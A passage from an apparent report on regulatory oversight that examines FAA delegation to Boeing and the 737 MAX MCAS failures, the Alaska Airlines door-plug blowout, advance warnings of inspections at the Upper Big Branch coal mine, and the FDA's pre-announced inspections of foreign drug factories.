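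The FAA can delegate those findings. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a programme under which it authorises a company to pick employees who make findings for the FAA. The fullest account of how this worked at Boeing is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, then called authorised representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 60 representatives.

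Before ODA, the FAA had delegated checks to company employees for decades, but it appointed them individually and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing appointed and managed these employees, and they communicated with the FAA's experts through Boeing managers. The FAA wanted this partly because its experts were getting too many enquiries.

### The case for delegation

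Delegation lets people who understand the product check it. Airliners have become so complex that the engineers who know a Boeing aircraft best mostly work for Boeing, and aviation regulators around the world rely on manufacturers' staff for the same reason. In principle, the FAA can leave routine, well-understood parts to the company and spend its time on new or dangerous ones. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

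Aviation's safety record, which has made it a popular model in proposals for regulating AI, also seemed to support delegation. Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines flew more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. This is good evidence that a country can delegate heavily and still have very safe flights, but it doesn't show how much delegation contributed. The record also covers only American airlines, so it leaves out the two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people on foreign airlines in aircraft that the FAA had certified. In May 2019, after both crashes, the FAA's acting head told foreign regulators that there had been one death in ten years.

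In 2015, before the crashes, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's checks on delegated work often turned up paperwork errors and little that was relevant to safety. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers and inspectors objected to a plan that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They argued that audits after approval were unlikely to find an unsafe design. The unions had jobs to protect, but they were right about the main risk, because a later audit checks whether the company did what it had planned, and a dangerous design can pass that check.

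### How MCAS became dangerous

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus, using a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967. The MAX's engines were larger than those of the previous model and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. When the wings met the oncoming air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack, pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance slacken, but FAA rules require a smooth response.

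Boeing first considered attaching small metal vanes to the wings. These proved unsatisfactory, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

The original version of MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions rare on passenger flights, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing's managers approved a redesign. MCAS could now act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. Boeing did not reanalyse what would happen if part of the redesigned system failed.

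The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, the software would push the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing had fitted a safer version to a military refuelling aircraft. That version compared at least two sensors and acted only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

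On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on that aircraft the day before, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the stabiliser. On 10 March 2019 the same sequence brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

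### What the FAA knew

Boeing denied having hidden MCAS. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had repeatedly identified the software by name to regulators and described it as new, and that FAA staff had watched the redesigned version in flight tests. The committee accepted that Boeing had told the FAA that MCAS existed, but objected to how Boeing described the system and what it left out.

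In 2013, Boeing employees discussed the risk that presenting the MCAS software as a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe it externally as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which was technically correct but made the software sound routine. One of Boeing's authorised representatives, who was supposed to act for the FAA, agreed to the plan.

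Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep describing it as routine. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had an option on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could cost Boeing $200 million, or nearly $400 million if Southwest bought them all.

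The most important fact Boeing kept from the FAA was the result of a simulator session in November 2012. MCAS activated when it shouldn't have, and a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six versions of an internal document, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it but didn't tell the FAA, because no rule required them to.

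The session showed that a pilot who was merely slow to react could lose the aircraft, though one slow reaction did not prove that airline pilots in general would fail. Boeing's document gave about four seconds as the typical reaction time, in line with the FAA's assumption. An FAA engineer who knew about the session would have had good reason to ask how easily the software could activate by mistake, and so might have learned that it relied on a single sensor.

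The 2016 redesign is a different kind of failure, because part of the FAA did know about it.

| FAA office | Its job on the 737 MAX | Knew of the redesign before the first crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle Aircraft Certification Office | Flight tests | Yes |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Overseeing certification plans and Boeing's representatives | No |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Setting pilot training requirements | No |

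The test pilots in the first office knew about the redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they didn't tell the other two offices. Boeing never updated the certification plans that would have alerted the oversight office. A few hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, its chief technical pilot asked the Aircraft Evaluation Group for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The group, which knew only about the weaker version, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew of the change when he asked, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud.

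A duty to disclose test results would have helped with the simulator session but done little about the redesign, because the FAA already had the information about the redesign and failed to get it to the people who needed it. Similarly, resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had signs of corrosion that never reached a specialist.

### What the FAA handed over

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing but kept the two safety analyses that covered MCAS, one of the stabiliser and one of the flight control computer. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 tasks. In December it accepted Boeing's stabiliser analysis and delegated final approval to Boeing's own representatives. In January 2017 it rejected the flight control computer analysis because of errors, and at the same time authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in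 March.

These dates suggest that the FAA did not misjudge MCAS from the start, because it identified the right documents and then delegated their review to Boeing's employees as the deadline approached. The most likely reason is a shortage of staff. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review's report by a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, found that the oversight office had only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little experience of certification. Insurance Journal (2019) reported the panel's conclusion that too few FAA specialists had worked on the design and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS.

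The panel thought closer involvement would probably have exposed the danger. If technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would likely have demanded an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and the company work through an unusual feature. The 737 MAX had 88 issue papers, but none dealt specifically with MCAS. The panel believed one on MCAS would have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

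That seems plausible, but an earlier Boeing aircraft, the 787 Dreamliner, gives some reason for caution. The FAA knew that the plane's lithium batteries could catch fire, and in 2007 it wrote nine special conditions for them. In January 2013 batteries on two aircraft failed, with fire and smoke, and the FAA grounded the fleet. A former FAA engineer testified that during certification a colleague had proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel container. FAA managers didn't support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who approved the batteries without one. After the fires, the FAA required a container. The agency already knew of the danger and had heard a workable remedy from its own staff, so better access to Boeing would not have helped much.

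### Pressure on the representatives

Boeing's representatives noticed some of the faults in MCAS. In December 2015, one asked colleagues whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled against repeated MCAS activations, a representative raised concerns about the activations and about faulty sensor readings. Boeing's test pilots and engineers explained away the concerns, which never reached the FAA.

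It is hard to tell how far fear kept the representatives quiet. In Boeing's November 2016 survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers on the 737 MAX later told the House committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem. The recorded cases, though, show few signs of open threats. Colleagues gave the representatives reassuring technical answers, which they accepted, perhaps because they had no independent engineer to consult.

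ODA made this more likely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's internal procedures discouraged representatives from discussing their concerns freely with the FAA. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that appointees under the older one "knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would. Under ODA, Boeing chose the representatives and continued to pay and supervise them. The FAA could still remove one who performed badly, but it seldom did, and in one case under the older system removal took more than three years.

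FAA staff also felt pressure from industry. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service said external pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of staff in the wider safety organisation responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. But managers overruled technical experts in the 787 battery decision and in two other cases that the House committee described, which suggests that the complaint had some basis.

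The FAA's financial penalties were too small to counter these pressures. In a settlement that took effect in 2016, Boeing paid $12 million to resolve 13 enforcement investigations, some of which involved representatives who had argued for the company's interests. It risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement. The full $36 million was less than a fifth of the minimum at stake in the Southwest contract alone.

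### A process that both sides followed

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 report by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The agency's own draft review after that crash found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no breach of the rules. The leakage at Davis-Besse had also stayed within its legal limit, so an inspector who checked only for violations would have passed both Boeing and the plant.

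The FAA understood the danger after the Lion Air crash, so secrecy by Boeing does not explain the agency's decision to let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing left the software as it was. The agency relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on a correction, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

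### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, and penalizes those that knowingly withhold it. This rule would make the simulator result much harder to withhold. The Act also bars the FAA from delegating findings on a critical design feature until the agency has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

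The law also requires the FAA to approve each new representative individually, though Boeing still chooses the candidates and pays their salaries. Neither the agency nor the company may forbid representatives to talk to FAA staff, and the law prohibits interference with their work. It extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees and set up an expert panel to examine safety culture at companies with delegated powers.

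Two months after the law passed, the DOT Office of Inspector General was not convinced that the FAA's oversight could identify the next serious problem in the work it delegated to Boeing. The office made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The FAA was using these tests to decide whether the 737 MAX could return to service. Even with an FAA observer present, such a test could give a misleading result if Boeing had prepared the pilots.

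The expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations from late 2023 and early 2024. The agency alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX that the representative considered non-compliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The representative apparently resisted, as the law intended, but the alleged pressure came three years after Congress had prohibited it.

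### The door plug

The reforms dealt mainly with designs, but the next serious failure began in the factory. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 16,000 feet, a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, known as a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, according to *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

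Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without putting back its four bolts. The plug then crept upwards over the 154 flights before the accident. Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators believed even one bolt could have prevented it. Boeing's procedures allowed only certain technicians to do this work, and none of them was on shift when somebody closed the plug. According to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, nobody properly documented the job, so no quality inspection followed. Investigators never found out who had closed the plug.

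An FAA inspector had almost no chance of catching this mistake. The records an inspector would normally read contained no sign of it, and an inspector could have seen it directly only by standing beside the right aircraft at the right time. If FAA staff watched 1% of all parts removals and recognised half of the faulty ones, they would have a 0.5% chance of catching a single faulty removal. If workers made the same kind of mistake 200 times, the chance of catching at least one would be about 63%.

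Boeing's workers had made such mistakes repeatedly. The safety board concluded in June 2025 that the accident's probable cause was Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its workers well enough for them to follow the parts-removal process. CBS News reported that the board also blamed the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning, which had failed to make sure that Boeing dealt with the recurring problem. Broderick reports in *Alaska Flight 1282 Probe Spotlights Boeing And FAA Shortcomings* that both Boeing and the FAA had known of chronic problems at the company. The FAA therefore had enough information to act on the pattern of mistakes that led to the accident, even though it could not have known about the four missing bolts.

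The formula for detection leaves out this last step. Finding a fault achieves little if the regulator treats each case as isolated and closes it once the company fixes that aircraft. A regulator needs a way to connect cases, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can when several findings share a cause.

### What a closer look found

After the blowout, the FAA spent six weeks auditing Boeing's 737 factory and Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage. It reported apparent breaches of the rules on controlling manufacturing processes, handling and storing parts, and checking finished products. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits and Spirit failed seven of 13, according to an FAA presentation that the *New York Times* reviewed. At Spirit, auditors saw mechanics check a door seal with a hotel key card and use washing-up liquid as a lubricant.

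Many of the failures behind Boeing's 37% failure rate involved workers departing from written procedures, and auditors look hard for problems after an accident, so the rate does not mean that 37% of its aircraft were unsafe. But in six weeks the FAA found many problems at factories it already oversaw, mostly by watching people work. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told the Senate in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off, focusing too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. The FAA then put more inspectors in the factories and had them talk to workers on the production line.

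The inspector general separately found weaknesses in how the FAA identified and resolved production problems at Boeing, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth. By June 2025 the safety board thought both Boeing and the FAA had improved but still needed to get better at identifying manufacturing risks, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

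The FAA also used its licensing power. In January 2024 it stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production and limited it to 38 aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after inspectors had reviewed the production lines. Four more aircraft a month, each worth tens of millions of dollars, matter far more to Boeing than a $3.1 million fine. The limit also gave the company a reason to satisfy inspectors before asking for an increase, whereas a fine comes after the violation.

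At the end of September 2025 the FAA began to return some of the checks to Boeing. It had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Under the new arrangement, Boeing's representatives and the FAA's inspectors issue them in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare its own results with Boeing's on similar aircraft, much like the Florida comparison of new and returning restaurant inspectors, though Boeing knows in which weeks the FAA issues the certificates. The FAA said the change would free its inspectors to watch earlier stages of production. That could well be a better use of their time, because cabin panels cover the door plug by the time an aircraft is ready for its final check.

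## The Upper Big Branch coal mine: a company that warned its workers of inspectors

Inspectors of underground coal mines in the United States may enter without a warrant, and it is a crime to warn anyone that they are coming. At the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, inspectors spent about 1,800 hours a year on site, nearly as many as the 2,018 hours of baseline inspection at a typical American reactor before the recent cuts. On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the mine killed 29 people.

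### What the law allows inspectors to do

The Mine Act of 1977 puts the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Department of Labor, in charge of inspecting mines. MSHA must inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year. Mines that release a lot of explosive gas also get spot inspections at irregular intervals. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld MSHA's power to enter mines without a warrant. MSHA must also approve each mine's plans for ventilation and roof support, which then bind the operator much as licence conditions would.

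An inspector who finds a violation writes a citation, and MSHA proposes a fine. For worse violations, the inspector can order miners out of the affected area until the operator fixes the problem. MSHA calls a violation that involves more than ordinary negligence an "unwarrantable failure".

The law also relies on self-reporting. The operator's own examiners must check working areas before and during every shift, and other parts of the mine every week. They must record every hazard in a book that miners and inspectors can read, and inspectors use the book to decide where to look.

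### How the mine exploded

The mine belonged to a subsidiary of Massey Energy. A machine called a shearer cut much of the mine's coal by moving back and forth along a long underground face. *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion*, by MSHA accident investigators Page, Watkins and colleagues, concluded that the shearer probably ignited a small amount of methane as it cut into sandstone. Two of the shearer's bits had worn flat and seven of its water sprays were missing. About two minutes later the flame reached more methane and caused a small explosion.

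That explosion would have stayed local if it had not thrown coal dust into the air. The dust caught fire and carried the blast through the mine, killing miners as far as 5,000 feet away. Operators are supposed to prevent this by spreading crushed limestone, known as rock dust, so that the coal dust cannot burn. The investigators found too little rock dust in 90.5% of the area the flame reached.

West Virginia's governor commissioned a separate inquiry. In its report, *Upper Big Branch*, McAteer, Beall and colleagues (2011) agreed that the operator could have prevented the explosion and blamed three failed layers of protection: the company's own examinations, MSHA and the state's mine safety office.

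### How much inspection the mine received

MSHA (2012) also reviewed its own work at the mine over the 18 months before the explosion. Its staff carried out six full inspections and 46 spot inspections and cited 684 violations. In fiscal year 2009, they issued more citations and orders for unwarrantable failures there than at any other mine in the country. On the day of the explosion, an inspector was underground about four miles away and left shortly before it happened.

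Citations and orders rose from 197 in 2008 to 517 in 2009. The mine also grew from 101 workers to 179, and inspectors spent more hours there, so the rise alone does not show that conditions got worse. But in the six months before the explosion, inspectors found unwarrantable failures more than nine times as often per hour of inspection as at other mines of the same type.

The fines were too small to matter much. MSHA proposed about $1.3 million for the 684 violations, or roughly a dollar for every ton of coal the mine produced in 2009 alone. Massey also contested many penalties. When Alpha Natural Resources bought the company in 2011, it inherited challenges to about 6,500 violations at former Massey mines, nearly a tenth of the national backlog.

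### How the warnings worked

Inspectors could arrive at the gate unannounced, but they had to travel a long way underground to reach the working areas. Many miners told Page and colleagues that, in the meantime, security guards alerted the mine office and dispatchers passed the news to foremen underground by radio or phone. One former worker said the warning went out as soon as inspectors crossed a bridge near the mine. Several dispatchers said that senior managers had told them to pass on the warnings and that there would be consequences if they didn't.

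Foremen used the warning to fix hazards before the inspector arrived. Crews spread rock dust and tightened the curtains that direct air to the coal face. Managers sent extra air to the area where the inspector was heading, which left less for miners elsewhere. If there was no time to fix a hazard, the foreman stopped production, so the inspector never saw the crew at work in those conditions.

The warnings gave inspectors almost no chance of detecting faults that a crew could quickly fix or hide. More visits of the same kind would have changed little, because each would have set off another warning.

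The operator also kept hazards out of the official book. Foremen wrote separate production and maintenance reports for managers, which included hazards missing from the book. A maintenance report from 1 March 2010 recorded that the shearer had run for the rest of a shift with eight sprays removed. A production report from the next day recorded 25 minutes spent clearing methane that had reached 1.5%. Witnesses said managers had pressed them not to write hazards in the book.

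Some of the required checks never took place. On the day of the explosion, the examiner responsible for the area behind the coal face carried a gas detector that nobody had switched on since 18 March. The operator also under-reported injuries. After an audit, MSHA revised the mine's 2009 rate of injuries causing lost work time upward from 5.8 to 10.2 per 200,000 hours worked, compared with a national average of 4.0.

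In interviews for the MSHA review, five inspectors said they had suspected that the mine was warning its workers of inspections, and two had heard guards announce an inspector's arrival. One of those two and a specialist who had also heard the announcement told a guard that this was not allowed. The specialist informed supervisors, but nobody issued a citation. Another inspector, who had once worked for Massey, said that announcing inspectors was general practice at its mines.

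MSHA rarely enforced the ban elsewhere either. In five years it had cited coal operators for advance notice only 11 times nationwide, and in up to ten of those cases it had first explicitly told the operator not to give such notice. Its manuals prohibited inspectors from revealing their own plans but gave no guidance on which actions by an operator broke the law. An operator could therefore expect a reprimand before any penalty, which made the ban a weak deterrent.

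### What inspectors could have seen anyway

The Secretary of Labor asked outside experts, the Independent Assessment Panel, to check MSHA's review of itself. The panel's *An Independent Panel Assessment of An Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012) accepted that concealment had made inspections less effective, but pointed out that the operator could not have hidden two of the main faults, the coal dust and the missing roof supports.

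| Fault | Part in the explosion | Could a warning hide it? | What inspectors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bits and missing sprays on the shearer | Ignited the methane | Partly, by stopping the machine | Last inspected the shearer on 23 March, before these faults arose |
| One row of extra roof supports instead of two | Roof fell and restricted the air, so methane built up | No | Inspected the passage four times without citing the fault |
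| Coal dust with too little rock dust | Spread the explosion through the mine | Only in small areas | Cited many violations but missed large accumulations |

Inspectors missed much of the dust because of how they looked for it. In older parts of the mine, MSHA's procedures called for judging the rock dust by eye, although studies had shown this to be unreliable. In some newly mined areas, inspectors took no samples because they were following out-of-date instructions. They also did not inspect some parts of the mine. The uninspected areas shrank from miles of airway early in the period to a few isolated areas by the last inspection, but the explosion passed through some of these.

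Even the official book contained plenty of evidence of hazards. On 96% of 90 working shifts in the month before the explosion, examiners wrote that one conveyor belt needed rock dust. In the first three months of 2010, the book for one group of airways listed more than 75 hazards and recorded only six as corrected. Inspectors could read all of this but made little use of it to find hazards or to show how long the operator had ignored them.

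MSHA had also lost track of a known methane hazard at the mine. In 2004 methane burst through cracks in the mine's floor, and the agency's technical staff suggested ways to reduce the danger from future bursts. The local office never had the operator add these measures to its ventilation plan. By 2009 the officials who remembered the event had left their positions, and the staff who reviewed the operator's new plan did not have the technical reports in their files.

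Inexperience explains much of this. Budget cuts before 2006 had reduced the number of inspectors, and all but one of those who led full inspections at Upper Big Branch had joined the agency after the cuts. They averaged 30 months' experience, including training, and the instructions for coal inspectors ran to more than 4,500 pages. Inspectors at Davis-Besse also had access to the evidence but lacked the knowledge to interpret it.

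MSHA's reviewers found no evidence that its staff's failings had caused the explosion. The Independent Assessment Panel didn't dispute that the operator was to blame, but thought timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it. This argument is most convincing for the dust, because if inspectors had made the operator treat the dust or stop work, a methane explosion would have had little fuel to help it spread, whatever had started it. The argument about roof supports requires two steps: a second row would have had to prevent the roof fall, and the better airflow would then have had to clear the methane.

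### Enforcement tools that MSHA did not use

MSHA could have gone beyond ordinary fines in several ways. Since 2006 it had been able to propose up to $220,000 for a "flagrant" violation, roughly one that an operator recklessly or repeatedly fails to correct and that could kill or seriously injure someone. Eight orders at Upper Big Branch met the agency's criteria for considering this penalty, but the district office sent none of them to headquarters. MSHA proposed a total of just over $240,000 for the eight, when the maximum would have been $1.76 million. Nationwide, district offices forwarded only 84 of the 318 coal mine violations that met the criteria, and MSHA assessed 33 of those as flagrant.

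The agency could also investigate individual managers for knowingly breaking the rules. Inspectors and two levels of their superiors recommended this in six cases at the mine. One case led to a preliminary inquiry, and none led to a full investigation. In one of the rejected cases, an inspector had found loose coal up to two feet deep along 112 feet of tunnel and measured 2.9% methane in the same part of the mine. The official in charge of special investigations wrote that the condition "did not pose a high degree of risk". He later said his group had been short of staff.

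The best-known failure involves the list of mines that MSHA's computer program flags for a potential pattern of serious violations. Flagged mines first get a warning and a chance to improve. If a mine has a pattern of serious violations, MSHA can give its operator a formal notice. If inspectors find another serious violation within 90 days of the notice, MSHA orders miners withdrawn from the affected area. Each further serious violation leads to another withdrawal order until an inspection of the whole mine finds none.

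A screening that covered the two years to the end of August 2009 missed Upper Big Branch because a programming error left eight citations out of the calculation. MSHA discovered this a week after the explosion. Without the error, the mine would have been on the list unless the agency had found mitigating circumstances.

This probably would not have prevented the explosion. An earlier screening had picked out the mine in 2007, when inspectors were finding 11.6 serious violations per 100 hours, against 6.2 at underground coal mines generally. MSHA told the operator to cut the rate by 30% in the first three months of 2008. The rate fell by 51%, to 5.7, and the mine escaped further action. An operator that can prepare for each inspector can more easily pass a test based on what inspectors find. MSHA also did not put any mine through the full procedure, which Congress created in 1977, until April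 2011.

### What the miners knew

The miners knew about the advance warnings of inspections, the weak airflow and the dust, and the Mine Act gave them several ways to tell inspectors. They could ask for an immediate inspection or call an anonymous hotline, and the law forbade the operator to punish them for doing so. Yet MSHA had received no complaint from the mine since June 2006.

Miners told Page and colleagues that they had expected to lose their jobs if they complained. A foreman said that Massey moved workers who complained onto night shifts or into mines with low tunnels. A senior manager suspended another foreman who had stopped production for an hour or two to repair the ventilation. In theory the law protected him, but that protection works only after the event and requires a worker to challenge the employer. Many miners spoke freely once 29 people had died and investigators were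 asking questions.

The Mine Act also lets a representative chosen by the miners accompany an inspector around the mine without losing pay. The representative can point out that the airflow was weaker an hour ago, or that the crew stopped cutting coal when the phone rang. Miners can choose a representative without a union, but a union makes it easier to organise this and to support the person who speaks up. Upper Big Branch had neither a union nor a designated representative.

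Some evidence suggests that unions make mines safer. Alison Morantz, a legal scholar who served on the independent panel, compared union and non-union underground coal mines between 1993 and 2010. She found that union mines had roughly 15 to 30% fewer traumatic injuries and 30 to 80% fewer deaths. They also reported more minor injuries, probably because they hid fewer of them. Earlier research on the 1970s and 1980s found no such benefit, and union mines may differ from others in ways the comparison did not capture. The study also cannot separate the effect of accompanying inspectors from that of other things unions do, such as bargaining over safety rules or backing workers who refuse dangerous jobs.

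### Prosecutions and surprise inspections

In October 2011 a federal jury convicted Hughie Stover, the mine's head of security, of lying to investigators and obstructing justice. He had told them that company policy prohibited warnings of inspections, though he had ordered guards to give them. He had also told a worker to dispose of documents. A jury later convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate safety standards, which was only a misdemeanour. He received a year in prison in April 2016, according to a headline listed in US Deadly Events' *2010 — April 5, Gas Explosion, Upper Big Branch Coal Mine, Montcoal*.

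Alpha settled with the government for about $209 million in December 2011. Global Energy Monitor's *Upper Big Branch Mine Disaster* puts the civil penalties for Upper Big Branch itself at $10.8 million, about eight times what MSHA had proposed for the 684 violations before the explosion.

In 2010 MSHA also began "impact inspections", in which experienced teams arrive without warning at mines with poor records or particular problems. Safety+Health's *MSHA crackdown yields thousands of citations* describes inspectors arriving in the late afternoon or evening, driving unmarked vehicles and seizing the mine's phones so that nobody could alert workers underground. These tactics address the weakness at Upper Big Branch, where inspectors surprised the guards but the company still warned the miners. Later that year MSHA allowed inspectors to refuse electronic tracking underground, since a company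 could use it to follow them.

By the end of 2011, MSHA had carried out 387 of these inspections and identified almost 7,700 violations, or about 20 per inspection. By September 2014, the totals had reached 823 inspections, 13,140 citations and 1,194 orders, according to Claims Journal's *192 Citations Issued During September Mine Inspections* (2014). Miners News later reported 188 violations at 15 mines in one month, apparently January 2024, or about 13 per mine. The lower rate could mean that mines had improved, or that MSHA had chosen less troubled mines or inspected them less thoroughly.

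These totals don't show how much the surprise achieved, because MSHA sent its best teams to mines it already expected to be bad. Experiments that vary only the timing or predictability of visits give better evidence. A similar problem affects MSHA's report that violations and injuries fell considerably at mines it warned in 2010 about a potential pattern of violations. The agency had picked those mines when their records were at their worst, so some would have improved anyway. Upper Big Branch had also halved its rate of serious violations after its 2007 warning.

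It is unclear how many impact inspections MSHA still carries out in 2026. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), a report by mine safety advocates, describes understaffing and funding cuts at the agency. MSHA has also proposed limiting its district managers' authority over mine plans, and National Law Review's *What MSHA's Deregulatory Push Means for Surface Mines* notes public concern that this could weaken oversight of individual sites. In the 18 months before the Upper Big Branch explosion, district managers used that authority to reject 24 of the operator's 75 proposed changes to the mine's ventilation plan.

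In November 2026, Plant Services' *U.S. Department of Labor finds no mining operations have significant reoccurring violations* reported that none of the country's roughly 12,000 mines met the criteria for a pattern notice in the past fiscal year. It was the third year in a row without a notice, and the head of MSHA also pointed to a record low injury rate in 2025. Mines may have become safer, but both figures also depend on how much inspectors find and operators report.

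## Drug factories abroad: inspections announced weeks ahead

The company at Upper Big Branch had its own system for warning workers that inspectors had arrived, but drug factories outside the United States usually got advance notice from the regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines sold in the country, often told them 12 weeks ahead, while it inspected American factories without warning. The same manufacturing rules apply to both, and by 2023 about 58% of the factories registered to supply the American market were abroad.

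### How the FDA approves drugs and inspects factories

A company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new prescription drug or a generic copy of an old one, so the approval acts as a licence for that product. The company must state in its application where it will make the drug. Before deciding, the FDA may send inspectors, whom it calls investigators, to check that the application's data are genuine and that the factory can make the drug properly. The agency can skip this visit if the factory has already passed an inspection for a similar or more complex product, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024).

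Once a drug is on sale, surveillance inspections check whether the factory follows good manufacturing practice, the FDA's rules on things like cleanliness, testing and record-keeping. The agency also carries out for-cause inspections when it receives a complaint or wants to check whether a factory has corrected earlier faults. It can't visit every factory each year. When it planned for fiscal year 2020, it had about 4,200 factories on its list and enough staff for 1,500 surveillance inspections. It gave priority to factories it had never inspected or had not inspected for five years, and chose the rest with a model that ranks them by risk.

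Each inspection ends in one of three results. "No action indicated" means that investigators found little or nothing wrong. "Voluntary action indicated" means that they found faults that the FDA leaves the company to correct. "Official action indicated" means that the faults are serious enough for the FDA to act. If the factory is abroad, the FDA can issue an import alert to stop the factory's drugs at the border. The agency generally lifts an alert only after a new inspection shows that the factory has solved its problems, according to *COVID-19 and Beyond*, the FDA's testimony to a Senate committee (Abdoo, 2020).

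Many over-the-counter medicines do not need individual approval, so a foreign factory can register with the FDA and start shipping them before any investigator has visited.

### Notice, translators and empty posts

Foreign inspections had several weaknesses besides advance notice. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2007) reported that the FDA relied on domestic inspectors who volunteered to go abroad. These inspectors typically visited several factories in one country on a fixed itinerary, so they could not easily stay longer when they found a problem. The FDA generally did not provide translators, and inspectors sometimes had to depend on an English-speaking representative of the factory. An employee who wanted to report a fault might therefore have had to speak through that representative.

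Little had changed by fiscal year 2018, when investigators based in the United States generally gave 12 weeks' notice. According to GAO, they took part in 90% of inspections in India, 73% in China and all inspections in other foreign countries. Investigators stationed at the FDA's offices in India and China gave at most five days' notice, but they took part in only 10% of inspections in India and 27% in China.

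Abdoo attributed the notice partly to arranging visas, travel and access to factories, and partly to the high cost of foreign inspections. These are real obstacles, but the notice gave companies time to prepare. At a U.S. House hearing in December 2019, a GAO official said investigators should see a factory's normal process, not its state "after 3 months of working with a contractor". A company can clean a room or complete missing paperwork in far less time. Notice is less useful for hiding a fault that takes months to fix, such as a badly designed building.

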